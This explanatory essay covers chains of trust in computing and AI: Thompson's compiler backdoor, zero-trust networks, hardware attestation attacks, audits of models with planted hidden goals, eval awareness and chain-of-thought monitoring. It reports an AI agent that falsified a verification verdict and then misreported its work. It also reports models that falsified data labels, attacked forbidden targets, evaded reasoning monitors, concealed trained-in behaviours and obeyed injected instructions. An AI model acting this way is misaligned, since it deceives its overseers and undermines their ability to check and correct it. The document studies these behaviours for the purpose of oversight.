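Companies used to protect their computers much as a castle protects its residents. A firewall kept outsiders away, and machines inside it could reach most of the others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the alternative in Special Publication 800-207 (2020). Every request for data goes through a procedure like this:

1. A subject, which may be a person, a program or a device, asks for a resource such as a file.
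2. A policy enforcement point, a gate in front of the resource, holds the request.
3. A policy engine decides whether to allow it. It consults an identity provider, which confirms who is asking, as well as records of the device's condition, activity logs, reports of current threats and the organisation's own rules.
4. A policy administrator carries out the decision by telling the gate to open a connection for this session or to keep it closed.
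5. While the session lasts, the system goes on checking. It can demand a new login or cut the connection.

Suppose the clinic keeps the records on its own server, and the firm's agent asks for the twelfth batch. The engine confirms the agent's identity and that its machine is up to date, then allows access to that batch only. If the agent normally opens 30 records a minute and suddenly opens 3,000, the engine can end the session.

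Rather than granting access to anyone on the right network, the clinic relies on the identity provider, the accuracy of the device records, and the people who write the engine's rules. NIST's list of threats includes an administrator who changes those rules, by mistake or on purpose.

A large share of the world's organisations rely on Microsoft to verify their users' identities. In 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to sign their own login tokens, the digital passes that show a user has already logged in. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business mailboxes too. The hackers read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. Any system that relied on Microsoft's verification would have accepted the tokens as valid. The US Cyber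 Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. Although the identity check failed, the State Department, one of the victims, discovered the intrusion by noticing unusual activity in mail logs that it paid extra to receive.

### Fewer parties, or only different ones

Zero trust reduces the number of machines an organisation has to depend on. Suppose an office has 2,000 devices, and each has an independent 0.1% chance a year of being hacked. There is then an 86% chance that at least one will be hacked in a given year. On the old kind of network, that device might let the hacker reach nearly everything, while on a zero-trust network the hacker can reach only what the device's user could open. The organisation now depends on far fewer machines, but one of them is the identity provider, and a hacker who controls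 it can pass as anyone.

A blockchain mostly gives its users different parties to trust. If the clinic paid by bank transfer, it would rely on two banks and the courts behind them. On Ethereum it relies on most of the groups in the table, whose members it mostly couldn't name. Each group can do less harm alone than a bank could. Validators can't take the clinic's money, and developers can't make users install a new version, as the founders of Ethereum Classic showed. The drawback is the lack of recourse that Schneier complained of.

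Defenders of these designs reply that concentrated trust is easier to protect if outsiders can inspect it. Once Microsoft knew about the stolen key, it could revoke the key and fix the flaw for every customer at once. Participants can also leave, as some members of the mining pool GHash.io did in 2014 when it approached half of Bitcoin's computing power. The pool also promised to stay below 40%. Crapis, who worked on the Ethereum escrow standard for AI agents, wants Ethereum to become the "global verifier of a machine economy", backed by hardware designs that anyone can examine. He concedes, however, that a hardware flaw usually defeats the software's protections.

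The reply is strongest when outsiders can spot a fault and insiders can act on it quickly. Anyone could read The DAO's code, and programmers had publicly described that type of bug days before the theft, but nobody stopped the contract in time. Mango Markets' operators could pause their platform, and prosecutors say they did so in response to Eisenberg's trades, although only after he had taken the money. Prosecutors use this to argue that people controlled the platform all along. They have a point, because anyone who can pause a platform to stop a theft can also pause it for a worse reason.

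### Identity systems for AI agents

AI agents that deal with strangers need a way to show who they are, and many still use an API key, a secret string that a program sends to a service. As with a signing key, a thief who copies it can pass as its owner. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites a survey in which 46% of over 1,600 technical leaders still used shared API keys for their agents. It also describes a proposal from Indicio, a company that sells digital identity systems. Organisations would issue signed credentials to agents, and published trust lists would show whose credentials to accept.

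In Indicio's example, a traveller asks an agent for an aisle seat costing no more than $1,500. The agent checks the airline's credential, and the airline's agent asks for proof that the traveller has authorised the payment. The traveller's phone holds the key and signs a mandate for that amount, airline and transaction, so nobody can reuse it for another purchase. This limits what a compromised agent could spend. Bybit's loss suggests that the phone must also show the traveller exactly what it is signing, even if the software that prepared the mandate is malicious. An AI agent may have an advantage over Bybit's employees here. If nobody has tampered with its own software, it can read the raw instruction and simulate its effects before signing, instead of relying on a web page's summary.

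Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the organisation that runs China's .cn domain, propose a system for finding and verifying agents in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*. Its design follows the system that translates web addresses. A root keeps a list of approved registries. Each registry confirms that an applicant controls the name it claims, then adds its own ending to the name, so the agent of abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. Other servers combine the registries' listings so that agents can search for a counterpart by ability. Certificates and public logs let agents check that the counterpart they reach is the one listed. The prototype took 58 milliseconds on average to register an agent and 25 to find one. The tests did not measure how often a registry would approve an impostor.

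Whoever runs the root decides which registries count and can tell the rest of the system to reject one. That is useful if criminals take over a registry, but a mistaken or malicious decision would cut off every agent the registry had listed. Ethereum's draft standard ERC-8004 takes a more open approach, with shared registries for agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work. This avoids a single gatekeeper but brings back the problem Sultanik and colleagues found in blockchains. Copying an AI agent costs almost nothing, so one dishonest firm could register a thousand agents and have them praise one another. To learn that the agents share an owner, the clinic would need something like a credential from a company registry, and would then be relying on that registry.

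These systems could still be valuable to the clinic by showing which company to hold responsible if its patients' records leak, but they would not show whether the agent is any good. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) favour blockchains as a shared layer for identity, permissions and payment, but say in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that a blockchain can't determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct or its information true. Indicio has demonstrated an AI agent checking a person's credential but, according to Biometric Update, has yet to show that unfamiliar agents can identify each other, establish who authorised them and complete a deal on their own.

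## How far down the chain of trust goes, from compilers to hardware

An expert could read every line of the Airlock's code for the clinic and still not know what the Airlock will do. People write programs as source code, which other people can read. A compiler, itself a program, translates the source code into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor follows. If the compiler adds something, the expert won't find it in the source code. Reading the compiler's own source code may not help either, because an older copy of the compiler translated it and could have added something too.

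### Thompson's compiler

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how someone could exploit this. Ken Thompson was one of the creators of the Unix operating system, and he gave the lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. His example was the compiler for the programming language C, and it had three steps:

1. He altered the compiler so that it recognised the source code of Unix's login program and added something while translating it. The finished program would accept either the user's own password or one that Thompson had chosen.
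2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this. But programmers had written the C compiler in C, so the compiler translated its own source code whenever they built a new version. Thompson made it recognise that source code too, and insert both alterations.
3. He translated the altered source code once, installed the result as the official compiler and put the original source code back.

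Anyone who then used the altered compiler to build a new one from the clean source code would get another altered compiler. The login program would still accept Thompson's password, with no trace of it in any source code.

A harmless example from the lecture shows how a compiler can pass on something that its source code doesn't contain. C programmers type "\v" for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. Whoever adds this feature to the compiler has to write the number 11 once. After that, the compiler's source code can define "\v" as "\v", because the installed compiler already translates it correctly. The number no longer appears in the source code, but every later compiler inherits it.

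Thompson warned that alterations get harder to find at lower levels. He thought a well-installed one in microcode, the built-in instructions that control a processor, would be almost impossible to detect. In the subtitle of his lecture, he suggested an alternative to checking: "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." The clinic would then have to judge the character of everyone whose tools the firm uses, most of whom the clinic could never identify.

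According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, Thompson has confirmed that he carried out the attack inside his own organisation. A mistake in the hidden code made the compiler grow by one byte each time it translated itself, and a colleague noticed. The colleague's group rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a lower-level language, unknowingly removing the hidden code.

### Checking one compiler with another

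David Wheeler's doctoral thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gives a full account of his test for Thompson's attack. The test starts with the source code of a compiler, *S*, the suspect machine code that supposedly came from it, *A*, and an unrelated compiler, *T*. Compiling *S* with *T* gives a new compiler, *X*. The files *A* and *X* will differ because *T* generates machine code differently, but if *A* is unaltered, they should behave identically, since both carry out *S*. Compiling *S* with *X* then gives *Y*. An unaltered *A* reproduces itself exactly when it compiles *S*, so *X* should produce the same copy, and *Y* should match *A* byte for byte. If *A* contains Thompson's alterations, *Y* will lack them and the files will differ.

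*T* can be slow, full of bugs, or even malicious in some unrelated way, as long as it has no alteration aimed at this particular compiler. An attacker would therefore have to tamper with both compilers before knowing which one Wheeler would choose. The test also requires the compiler to give the same output every time. A match only shows that *A* does what *S* describes, so somebody still has to read *S*.

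Reproducible builds apply a simpler version of this idea to ordinary programs. Developers remove everything that makes two builds of the same source code differ, such as time stamps, so that anyone can repeat the build and compare the result with the published file. In early 2020, attackers began adding a back door to a product of the software company SolarWinds during the build. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered version. If customers had been able to rebuild the product from its source code, they would have seen a mismatch. But if everyone repeats a build with the same altered compiler, they will all get the same bad file.

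Another remedy is to start with so little machine code that an expert can check it by hand. In 2023, the developers of GNU Guix, a free system for distributing software, announced that they could build its packages from a starting program of 357 bytes. That program can build only a slightly better one, but after many such steps the chain reaches a modern compiler. The process still relies on a processor, and on an operating system and a build program that already exist as machine code.

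All three methods connect machine code to source code, but none of them detects malicious content in the source code or the other files that developers release. In 2024, an engineer investigating logins that took half a second too long discovered a back door in XZ Utils, compression software that many Linux systems include. Thompson's subtitle suggests trusting the people who wrote the software, but the back door came from a contributor who had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust.

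### What remains after a proof

A formal proof covers every run of a program, so it seems to offer more than reading the code does. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examines three systems that have such proofs and that let several computers share data and agree on it. It reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs.

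In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet tried to shrink this remainder using AI agents. The agents, running mostly on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 132,000 lines of proofs and verified code. No human reviewed any of it. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which agents had also drafted.

The project targeted a weak point in many verification tools. These tools turn the question of whether a program is correct into a large logic puzzle and pass it to another program, called a solver. The original program is correct if the puzzle has no solution. A solver that finds a solution can output it, but when it reports that none exists, there is nothing to inspect. Philipp therefore requires the solver to supply a certificate.

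In a puzzle from the paper, *x* and *y* can each be true or false, and there are four rules: "*x* or *y*", "*x* or not *y*", "not *x* or *y*", and "not *x* or not *y*". The certificate proves in two steps that no choice of values satisfies all four. If *x* is false, the first rule makes *y* true, which breaks the second rule, so *x* must be true. Then the third rule makes *y* true, which breaks the fourth. A checker that receives these steps, with the names of the rules, doesn't have to search, so it can be small enough to verify. Philipp's agents built two checkers for most types of certificate, with separate code and different compilers and proof tools. Between them, the checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver answers behind 20 verified programs, three of which were checkers themselves.

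The certificates proved useful, as Philipp reports faults in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. One of these checkers followed an old convention that treats a number with a leading zero as base 8, so it read −010 as −8 and accepted a proof that a solvable puzzle had no solution. One solver produced a valid proof for a different puzzle from the one it had received. The Airlock avoids this problem by forming the statement itself, although it still has to read it correctly.

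Philipp writes that "Zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it", and lists what must still be trusted. A person has to review about 5,100 lines of specifications, including the versions restated for the faster checkers. Nobody has read the roughly 9,800 other lines that read the input, print the verdicts and police the agents. The compilers, the core of a proof assistant and the part of the verification tool that first translates a program into logic must also be trusted. Philipp knows of three bugs in that last part that each let someone "verify" a false claim. They don't undermine the result, because every certificate also passed a checker that doesn't use the tool.

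Deliberate attacks on the system exposed the same kind of weakness that Fonseca and colleagues had found. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary code around them had six gaps. In one case, an AI agent assigned to deceive the system changed the function that prints the verdict, so that a hidden setting made it print "verified" for a rejected proof. The agent then claimed in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp closed the gaps, but the protective tools still run under the agents' own user account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

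### Keys inside chips

Philipp doesn't consider attacks on hardware, and neither do most proofs about software. The clinic has to, because attestation depends on a chip. Makers such as Intel and AMD arrange for each processor to hold a secret key, and they certify these keys with a root key of their own. Nothing else in the chain checks the root key, so anyone who obtained it could certify a key for a nonexistent processor and use it to forge attestations for any software.

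The key of a single real processor would be nearly as useful to a cheat. A firm with a leaked key could process the records on an unprotected computer and send flawless reports until the maker found out which key had leaked and revoked it.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to the machine and equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems. The AMD keys belonged to software inside the protected region, but the Intel keys included attestation keys, which let the researchers forge reports that passed as genuine, including reports that an AI model was running on protected Nvidia hardware when it was not. Two studies published a few weeks earlier had broken similar protections on machines with an older type of memory. Intel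 and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against attacks of this kind.

Allen and colleagues say that nearly half of Ethereum's blocks are built with trusted hardware. TEE.fail showed that forged attestation reports could expose confidential transactions in one network that builds blocks this way.

Chipmakers respond differently to faults that an attacker can exploit without touching the machine. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let whoever controls a server interfere with the protected programs on it. AMD issued a fix.

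The clinic wants attestation mainly as protection against the firm, but if the firm owns the machine, it has the physical access that the chip's makers exclude from their guarantees. The clinic would do better to insist that the software run in a large cloud company's data centre, where the firm would need an accomplice to get that access. The clinic would then rely on the cloud company's locks and staff as well as on the chip, but both protections would have to fail at once to leave it exposed.

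Checking a chip is much harder than checking 357 bytes. A large modern processor has tens of billions of transistors, and the company that designs it often buys parts of the design from others and has a different company manufacture it. To compare a finished chip with its design, a laboratory has to strip it and photograph it layer by layer, which destroys it. The clinic could use this method to confirm that a sample chip matched its design, but it could not test the chip in the firm's machine and leave it working.

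In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues compared four chips with their design files. One group hid 40 differences between the chips and the files, and another group found 37 of them using microscope images. The three it missed were all in the chip with the smallest features, and the features of today's leading processors are much smaller. The researchers also had the design files, which makers rarely share.

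### Whether the chain ends

In practice, every chain of checks ends in a part that nothing else checks, so the clinic can't be certain that any check is reliable. A sceptic could argue that the clinic is therefore never entitled to rely on one, but the chance of failure doesn't have to be high. The clinic can ask how likely the unchecked part is to be bad, and it can use more than one chain.

Suppose the clinic relies on a specification, a compiler, an operating system, a chip and the chip maker's key, and each has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that would let the records leak. One flaw is enough, so the chance that the protection fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Now suppose the clinic sends the records only if two separate systems, with nothing in common, both approve the firm's software. These are the results:

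| Arrangement | Chance that a leak gets through |
|---|---|
| One system | 4.9% |
| Two systems with nothing in common | 0.24% |
| Two systems that share a specification | 1.15% |
| Three systems that share a specification | 1.01% |

Two fully separate systems cut the risk to a twentieth of what it is with one. If they share a specification that has a 1% chance of being wrong, a mistake in it defeats both, so the risk stays at least 1% however many systems are added. Halving that chance would lower the risk for two systems to about 0.65%, a bigger reduction than adding a third system would bring.

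Hardware from different vendors and software from separate teams don't necessarily fail independently. TEE.fail extracted secrets from both Intel and AMD machines, so a firm that owns one of each might defeat both with the same equipment. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

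Philipp cites this experiment when discussing the project's limits. Agents working separately wrote the two checkers, but nearly all of them used the same AI model. Different tools check the proofs, which limits the damage. The specifications and reviews have no similar protection, and Philipp suggests using a second family of models.

Separate systems together also refuse more honest software, even when they work properly. If each one wrongly refuses it 2% of the time, two of them will refuse it about 4% of the time.

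The regress argument is therefore weaker than it looks for compilers, where each step down can be smaller and easier to inspect, and where an attacker has to corrupt tools the checker hasn't chosen yet. It is stronger for hardware, where the bottom layer is the most complicated, a few companies make most of it, and customers can't examine their own chips. For a $500 job, a chain that ends with one of those companies may well be good enough, because the company would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain from the clinic's records. The clinic then relies on an estimate of the chip maker's interests, but doesn't need to judge the firm's interests.

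### A verifier in its counterpart's hands

The clinic can check the firm because the clinic learned the firm's public key from a source that the firm doesn't control, runs the check on its own machine and keeps its own records. If the firm hosted the clinic's agent, it could show the agent a forged key, a forged result and false records.

AI systems are normally in this position with the companies that develop them. A developer chooses what its system reads and remembers, and shapes what it believes through training. The system could still follow the two-step argument about *x* and *y*, which needs no outside facts. But to learn anything from a signature, it has to know whose key it is looking at, and the developer may have supplied the key.

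Some researchers worry about this because they want people to be able to make deals with AI systems whose goals differ from ours. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) describes a deal in which an AI system works safely and usefully for a fixed period, and people compensate it later if they can verify that it did so and that it will spend the reward acceptably. People can run these checks, at least in principle, but the AI system has to trust that they will pay.

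An AI system also has specific reasons to doubt people's promises. *Being honest with AIs*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that developers control what these systems see and already test them on made-up scenarios, so a generous offer might be another test. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concludes that people would have to offer better terms to make up for the doubt. If a system would accept a guaranteed reward of 10 but thinks a promised reward has only a one in four chance of arriving, the promised reward has to be 40.

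A developer that can erase its system's memory has a further advantage. If the system would refuse a doubtful offer nine times out of ten, the developer could keep restarting it with no memory of its refusals and repeating the offer, with a 90% chance of at least one acceptance within 22 attempts. The Airlock prevents this trick with hotel ratings by reusing its first answer, but here the party making the offer would be running the Airlock.

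One option is to involve someone the developer can't easily control. In the 2025 proposal, the AI system relies on a promise from a particular person who has legal rights against the developer, so the developer's word matters less. The system still has to establish that the message comes from that person. A developer could easily fake a short email, but a live video call would be harder to fake, and faking a whole internet that mentions the deal in a thousand consistent places would take great effort. A system that works on the open internet can therefore check more than a system that receives only short, edited texts, but it is also harder for people to control.

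Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, proposes instead that the developer adopt a standing honesty policy so that its AI systems could believe its genuine offers. People outside the company could notice violations and complain. An AI system would still learn about the policy and any complaints through channels that the developer controls.

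*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon. This shortens the time in which the AI system is exposed to a broken promise, but the developer could fake the evidence of payment as well as the offer. The system still has to estimate how likely its developer is to lie, which depends on what the developer wants and what it would lose if the lie came out.

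## Whether an AI system's goals can be inspected directly

A developer can look inside an AI system, although the system can't do the same to its developer to find out whether an offer is honest. The model is a file of numbers that engineers can copy, test thousands of times and examine while it runs. Some researchers hope to read a system's goals this way. If they could, the clinic could learn the goals of the firm's agent from a test result, and verification would provide the understanding that critics say it lacks.

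### What such a check would have to show

Suppose a laboratory certifies that the firm's agent has no interest in selling medical records. For the clinic to rely on the certificate, four things would have to be true:

1. The laboratory inspected the system that will do the job, with the same weights, instructions, memory and tools.
2. Its method can find a goal that the system doesn't reveal when asked.
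3. The goal it found also governs what the system does with real records when nobody is testing it.
4. The description of the goal is exact enough to predict conduct. "It wants to help clients" wouldn't settle whether the agent will report two dangerous drugs.

Attestation can only identify the system, by showing that the firm is running weights with a particular fingerprint. Nobody can read a goal from those billions of numbers the way an expert can read a spending limit in a program. The same weights can also be used to pursue opposite goals. In the experiment with programs written by Kimi-K2, one model played cooperative or deceptive strategies depending on its instructions.

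Attestation could still let the clinic rely on a good inspection. The firm and the clinic could agree on an inspection program, and protected hardware could run it on the firm's weights and sign the result without revealing the weights to anyone. The signature would confirm only that the agreed program produced that result from those weights, so the clinic would still need to know how good the inspection is.

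### Developers and outsiders

Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes two kinds of verification. In internal verification, people question a system they control. In external verification, someone else controls the system and tries to signal to outsiders that it has certain properties. The outsiders face all the technical difficulties that insiders do, and they also have to decide whether to believe the signal.

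A developer has the model's weights, training records and written reasoning, and as many tests as it can afford, while the clinic has a signed claim and some conversations. Professional evaluators have a level of access in between, sometimes closer to the clinic's than one might expect. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. It compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

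Trager thinks competition makes external verification important. If researchers find a way to make systems safer at every level of performance, rival developers may use the improvement to push performance further and gain little extra safety. A developer would have less reason to do this if it could check that its rivals were holding back too.

### Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers can measure how well an inspection works by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and seeing whether an auditor finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everybody else normally. The researchers then trained the models not to admit these behaviours. An AI auditor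 running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, and a run counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten guesses was right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only a chat window and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format in which the target had learned to conceal its behaviour. Tools that read the target's internal activity did worse overall but sometimes helped. One, which splits the activity into recognisable features, raised detection of one model's bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

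The training method made a large difference to how often auditors succeeded. Averaged over all the tools, they succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations rather than from documents describing it, and their training had penalised confessions.

Suppose the clinic thinks there is a 10% chance that the firm's agent has a hidden goal that matters. If an audit finds such goals 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it finds them 22.2% of the time, a clean result lowers it only to about 8%. Assuming no false alarms is generous. The benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a clean model, because every model in it had something to find, but one tool meant to make the models more honest often led them to admit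 to faults they didn't have.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces. However, Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable auditors may make better use of the tools.

Experiments suggest that human auditors do better when they have access to more than a model's answers. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective, while the fourth, which had neither the weights nor the training data, did not. In another study, questioning models from the outside was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed. A dishonest firm could also find out which audit the clinic requires and train its agent to pass it, an advantage the models in these experiments did not have.

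### Systems that recognise a test

Audits and other tests are a poor guide to how an AI system normally behaves if it acts differently when it believes that someone is checking. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of a method for reducing covert misconduct, such as lying or sabotage, by training a model to read and reason about a set of rules before it acts. OpenAI reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for its model o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But according to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the models' increasing ability to recognise the tests complicates these results.

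Hobbhahn (2025), of Apollo, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. Some of the reduction in covert behaviour may therefore have come from models noticing the test. He gives rates of such awareness of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These are different models, so the figures don't show how much training changed any one of them.

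At a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's figure rose to 50.6% at the highest setting. In one of these tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo believes that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model recognised so many tests and there was so little time for testing.

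Recognising a test doesn't always change the result. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on the same set of past coding tasks and compared only the ones where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol. The comparison may include cases where a model recognised the test without writing it down.

### Reading the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use programs to monitor this text for signs of misconduct. Of the methods in regular use, this comes closest to inspecting a system's aims.

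OpenAI reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning became harder with Astra. Astra's reasoning was less likely than that of earlier models to contain incriminating information, and the model had more control over what it wrote there. In one test, Astra shortened its reasoning when told about the monitor, and occasionally escaped detection as a result. Astra can also do much more without any written reasoning. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

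Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and in most of its other tests Astra broke rules less often than its predecessor. The findings are therefore evidence that a monitor would be more likely to miss misconduct by Astra, but not that Astra has goals it is trying to hide.

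Astra's "looped" design reuses the same layers of the network several times. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts fear other companies will eventually take the technique so far that people can't read any of a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

### Reading the internal activity

Interpretability researchers try not to rely on what a model writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates how, on average across many contexts, a pattern of activity inside a model affects what the model will eventually write. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes this as identifying the concepts that the activity is "poised to verbalize".

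A developer could use such a tool to look for the concept of a test in a model whose written reasoning doesn't mention one. But finding a concept doesn't show what the model's goal is, since an agent that guards patients' records against theft and one that plans to steal them would both represent theft. The tool also covers only part of the model. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the finding as a set of reportable contents in a band of middle layers. Much of the processing happens elsewhere, and a habit that never becomes reportable could still affect what the agent does.

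### Similarity instead of goals

The clinic's agent might not need to know the other agent's goals if it knew that the two make decisions in much the same way. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies agents that learn only one number about each other, which measures how much their policies differ. Suppose the clinic and the firm face the Prisoner's Dilemma again. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and if only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both submit the policy "cooperate if the difference is at most 0.1". If the firm switches to a policy that always cheats, the measured difference rises above 0.1, the clinic's agent cheats too, and the firm gets 1 instead of 3.

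This works only if the measure detects the change. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest studying agents that observe their similarity more realistically, and they hope for more robust cooperation than their experiments achieved.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a similarity score between 0% and 100% and had them play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of them always cheated at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached about 80%. GPT-5.4 mini cheated at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its games at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. The researchers collected only ten answers for each setting, so small differences mean little.

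Philosophers disagree about whether cooperating makes sense here. Causal decision theory recommends cheating because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other agent's choice. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do, but an agent using it still has to interpret the score. Suppose it takes a score of *p* as the probability that the other agent will make the same choice. Cooperating then earns 3*p*. If the other agent would otherwise always cheat, cheating earns 1, so the agent should cooperate when *p* is above 1/3. If the other agent would otherwise make the opposite choice, cheating earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so *p* has to be above 5/7. Kundu and colleagues found models using both assumptions, though the first was much more common.

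Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise, and some models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A firm that could forge the score could exploit such agents. Even a genuine score would leave out much of what the clinic wants to know. Two agents running on the same model may make the same choice about cheating, but one still works for a buyer and the other for a seller.

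### A record of conduct, or a copy

The clinic could instead ask how the agent has behaved across many different tests. But an agent could pass every test and then cheat in a real deal. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter this only if the agent can't tell a real deal from a test.

An AI system's behavior can depend heavily on the test, as Astra's results show. OpenAI gave Astra the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted an easier target that was out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks on the forbidden target in 55.4% of its attempts, and Astra made none. AISI then placed Astra in simulated security exercises where the internet seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra carried out out-of-bounds attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI doesn't yet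 know how much of this behavior was due to Astra noticing that the exercise was a simulation. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have expected Astra to stay within bounds. Writing down an obvious prohibition may also protect the clinic more than collecting another good test result.

Running a copy of the agent on the job itself would be a closer test. OpenAI did something like this with 54,218 past tasks from its own staff. It removed the last turn of each conversation, had Astra write a new one, and used another model to simulate the tools. A judge model that saw both versions and had to pick the real one chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol.

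This predicts how often something will go wrong, not what an agent will do in a particular deal. If the clinic's jobs were like those tasks, the clinic would have about a 47% chance of at least one serious flag in 1,000 jobs. OpenAI also needed a large store of real conversations, which the clinic doesn't have. The firm could run a copy of its agent on decoy records for the clinic, but if the copy recognised the decoys, this would be no better than any other test.

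### The costs of being readable

Even a perfect inspection could harm the system's owner. Suppose the file is worth $600 to the clinic. If the clinic could see that the firm's agent would accept anything above $450, it would offer $451. Conditional disclosure can prevent this, but only if the agents can make binding commitments about how they will use what they learn.

Inspection could reveal more than prices. Some of the AuditBench models agreed with users even when the users were wrong. A clinic that found this tendency in the firm's agent could insist that good work was incomplete and demand a refund. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, three other programs could exploit the program that always cooperates, but none could exploit the proof-based one. An agent known to be cooperative is safer if it is also known to check the other party.

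Openness between agents can also harm people outside the deal, since it may help AI systems that are meant to check one another to collude. Duclaux and colleagues found that collusion may require little information. When their programs needed to be only 50% confident in each other, full cooperation became possible once a signal removed 7% to 14% of the uncertainty about the other program, depending on the kind of signal. They argue that designers should control what such agents can learn about one another.

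Letting AI systems read each other's reasoning may be especially risky. Kundu and colleagues found that models that read each other's answers and reasoning consistently judged one another to be very similar, and that this produced cooperation more reliably than ready-made scores did. Nobody has shown that reading another system's reasoning would make an AI monitor lenient. But OpenAI found that when strangers' messages on a simulated message board urged agents to misbehave, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples, while Astra never did.

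An auditor could limit these risks by reading the system and telling the counterpart only what it needs to know, such as whether the agent has instructions to keep a copy of the records. The firm wouldn't have to reveal its lowest price, and the two agents would learn little that could help them collude. The clinic would then rely on the auditor's skill and honesty, and the auditor would need the developer to provide access.
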